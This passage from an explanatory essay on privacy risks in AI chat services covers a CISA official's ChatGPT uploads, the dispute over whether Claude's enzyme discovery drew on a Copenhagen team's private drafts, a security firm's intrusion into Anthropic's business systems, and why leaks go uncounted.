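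We don't know how many of these users misunderstood the box, since some may have wanted an audience. No one has confirmed that the supposed lawyer was a lawyer.

### Government documents on a consumer account

In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT while he was acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US government networks. Sakellariadis (2026) first reported the uploads in Politico, citing four officials at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, who said the uploads had set off several automated warnings meant to stop material from leaving federal networks. The documents were not classified, but some were marked "for official use only", a label for sensitive information that is not for public release.

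Gottumukkala had asked for special permission to use ChatGPT, which the department blocked for most employees. A CISA spokeswoman confirmed in MeriTalk's *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception* that he had received permission "with DHS controls in place", and called his use short-term and limited. The permission may have reassured him, but it did not change what OpenAI's consumer terms allowed the company to do with the files. Deleting the chats might not have erased them, because the preservation order in the New York Times' lawsuit was in force that summer.

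Cyber Security News' *CISA Chief Uploaded Sensitive Documents into Public ChatGPT* dates the uploads to early August, but CISA said that Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July. If the August date is right, he may have uploaded the files after his permitted use had ended. In a letter to Gottumukkala, US Senator Chuck Grassley (2026) cited reports that the department had reviewed whether the uploads exposed government information. No public evidence shows that anyone misused the documents.

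The public knows about this case because network sensors detected the uploads and officials talked to a reporter. If Gottumukkala had typed the same text into his own phone at home, the sensors would not have recorded it.

### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced a biological discovery in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. CRISPR, now the basis of a gene-editing technology, first attracted attention as an unusual repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. Claude found a similar pattern in viruses that infect bacteria, with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

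According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. The agents collected over 200,000 examples of reverse transcriptase, a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. From these they picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and they wrote reports on 20. The system Anthropic announced combines one such enzyme, already known from earlier studies, with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. Its function is unknown, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes.

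Within days, the New York Times reported that a team at the University of Copenhagen had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. The Irish Times reprinted the story as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, the biologist who raised the matter, first came across the enzymes in 2022. His team called them "jumbotrons", after the jumbo phages (unusually large viruses) that carry them. The team had also known about the repeats for more than a year, but had published none of this.

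According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), the team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre also kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of the enzyme systems on a private Claude account. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that the team had used the models for three years. This routine use fits the common account that people grow more comfortable with AI tools over time, but there is no record of whether the team was more cautious at first. They may also have shared their drafts simply because the work required it.

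Mestre told the Times he was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on his team's information. In CNN's October report, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), he said the two groups had made "essentially the same finding", but he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had depended on more human direction and earlier knowledge than "autonomous discovery" implies.

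Anthropic told the Times that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to such transcripts. The first statement doesn't contradict Mestre, whose work was unpublished. The other two, if true, rule out the most direct ways his chats could have contributed to the discovery.

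The similarity of the findings is weak evidence of a leak. The repeats are in the viruses' DNA, so two competent groups that examine the same stretch should both find them. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that many people in the field knew about these systems. The evidence would be much stronger if Claude's reports had called the enzymes "jumbotrons" or repeated a mistake from the Copenhagen drafts.

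A leak could also leave no such trace. A model trained on the drafts might rate this candidate as more interesting than thousands of others without repeating any wording from the drafts. Each of the main explanations would therefore need its own test.

| How Claude could have come to pick out the system | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|
| It found the system independently | A model trained before the team shared its findings also picks out the system |
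| It learned from the team's chats | The team's text is in the training data, and a model trained without it rarely picks out the system |
| Anthropic's staff read the chats and steered the search | Access logs show who opened the chats, and the instructions reflect what they read |
| Anthropic's scientists knew of such systems from their field | Their notes and instructions to the agents point towards them |

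In the first row's test, an older model might miss the system just because it is less capable. A fairer test would compare two equally capable models, one trained with the drafts and one without, but training a second model just to settle a dispute would be expensive.

Anthropic's technical report gives some evidence on the last row. According to Bot Mutiny, the search ran "without human intervention" until the agents delivered their reports, and the scientists then directed further analysis. Humans could still have had influence through the first prompt and the later work. All six signatories work for Anthropic, so the report isn't independent evidence.

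Mestre could use dated drafts to show when his team knew about the repeats. The drafts would help him claim priority, but they could not show that anything passed from his account to Anthropic's laboratory. He had used Claude regularly for three years, but he did not trust it enough to keep using it when he had a suspicion he could not prove. Despite the company's denial, he said he would stop using Claude, and in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026), he recommended that others look for alternatives.

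### Why a user cannot check from inside a chat

Almost all the evidence in the table is on Anthropic's computers. Users can't tell from a chat window whether an employee has opened the conversation or whether the company has copied it into a training set.

Asking a chatbot whether it was trained on particular material doesn't help, because a language model cannot look through its training data. It produces a plausible answer from what it has learned and any instructions the company has given it. Claude's answer about whether Mestre's drafts were in its training data would therefore not be evidence for or against Anthropic's denial.

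He could instead ask a new model about the repeats. If it described them correctly, it might have learned about them from his drafts, worked them out from public data, or retrieved them from his earlier chats through a memory feature. If it couldn't describe them, it might still have trained on the drafts, because models reproduce only a small part of their training text.

Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that the company trained on his drafts. He estimates that a model trained on them would reveal the finding in 5% of such tests, and that any other model would produce it in 1%. If the model reveals nothing, his estimate should fall only from 10% to about 9.6%:

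(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.096

If the model does describe the repeats, his estimate should rise to about 36%, which is cause for concern but far from proof.

A user can get somewhat better evidence of whether a draft was used for training by adding a unique invented phrase before uploading it. If a later model completed the phrase without access to the user's earlier chats, that would be strong evidence of training, since the phrase exists nowhere else. Failure to complete it would still be only weak evidence against training, because a model is unlikely to memorise a phrase that appears only once in its training data.

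Anthropic's consumer terms don't settle the question either. Since autumn 2025, they have allowed the company to train on chats if the user's settings permit it, but the company told the Times that Claude had not trained on any user transcripts. Both can be true, because Anthropic may not have used the permission, or its denial may cover only the models used in the search. An independent auditor with access to the training data and the staff logs could check and report the result without publishing anyone's chats.

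### An intrusion through another company's software

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through another company's software and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

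The customers had shared these details to get an account, and probably gave them much less thought than their prompts. Neither switching off training nor zero data retention would have protected the details, because a company still keeps records of its customers. Contact details can also help an attacker reach the chats. A criminal who knows that a lawyer has a Claude account could send her a convincing warning about it, with a link to a fake login page.

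The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. The finding that no conversations were exposed comes from Anthropic itself, and customers cannot check it. No public evidence shows whether anyone with worse intentions had used the same route earlier.

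### Leaks that nobody counts

A single well-documented case can show that a kind of harm is possible. The search results show that a sharing feature can publish private chats, and the Cathedral intrusion shows that intruders can reach an AI company's records through a supplier's software. None of these five cases shows that a model learned one user's secret and revealed it to someone else, the outcome many people fear most. That may be because such leaks are rare or because they are the hardest kind to prove.

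Known cases cannot show how often harm occurs, because we don't know how many leaks remain hidden. Suppose 10,000 leaks happen in a year. Victims notice one in 20, investigators trace one in 20 of those to an AI tool, and one in five of the traced leaks becomes public. That makes five public cases (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2). There would also be five if only 100 leaks happened but victims noticed half, investigators traced half of those, and the same share became public (100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2).

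In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Because OpenAI had complete records, it could calculate that the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. That figure covers only this bug and doesn't measure how often such bugs occur.

Many leaks would be hard to notice. If a company learns the lowest price its opponent will accept, it bargains harder, and the opponent's lawyer may never suspect that her prompt was the source. A patient whose history reaches an insurer may see only a higher premium. The harm can also come years later, when nobody remembers the upload.

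People who discover a leak often have reasons to keep it quiet. An employee may fear dismissal, and a law firm may fear losing clients. A hospital may have a legal duty to report a breach, but it cannot report an upload from a physician's personal account if it never learns of the upload. The cases that become public tend to involve famous companies or senior officials, so they are a poor sample of ordinary clinics and law offices.

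News reports can also make leaks seem more common than they are by treating an upload as proof that outsiders obtained the material. On present evidence, it would be wrong to count Samsung, CISA or the Copenhagen dispute as a confirmed leak to outsiders.

Researchers could estimate the rate of some leaks with decoys. They could paste 1,000 invented client files into consumer accounts, each with a unique telephone number, and wait for calls. If nobody called within a year, they could be 95% confident that the chance of a file leading to a call in that time was below about 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,000), assuming calls to different numbers are independent. The test would detect a thief who called the number, but not a reviewer who only read the file or a competitor who learned from it.
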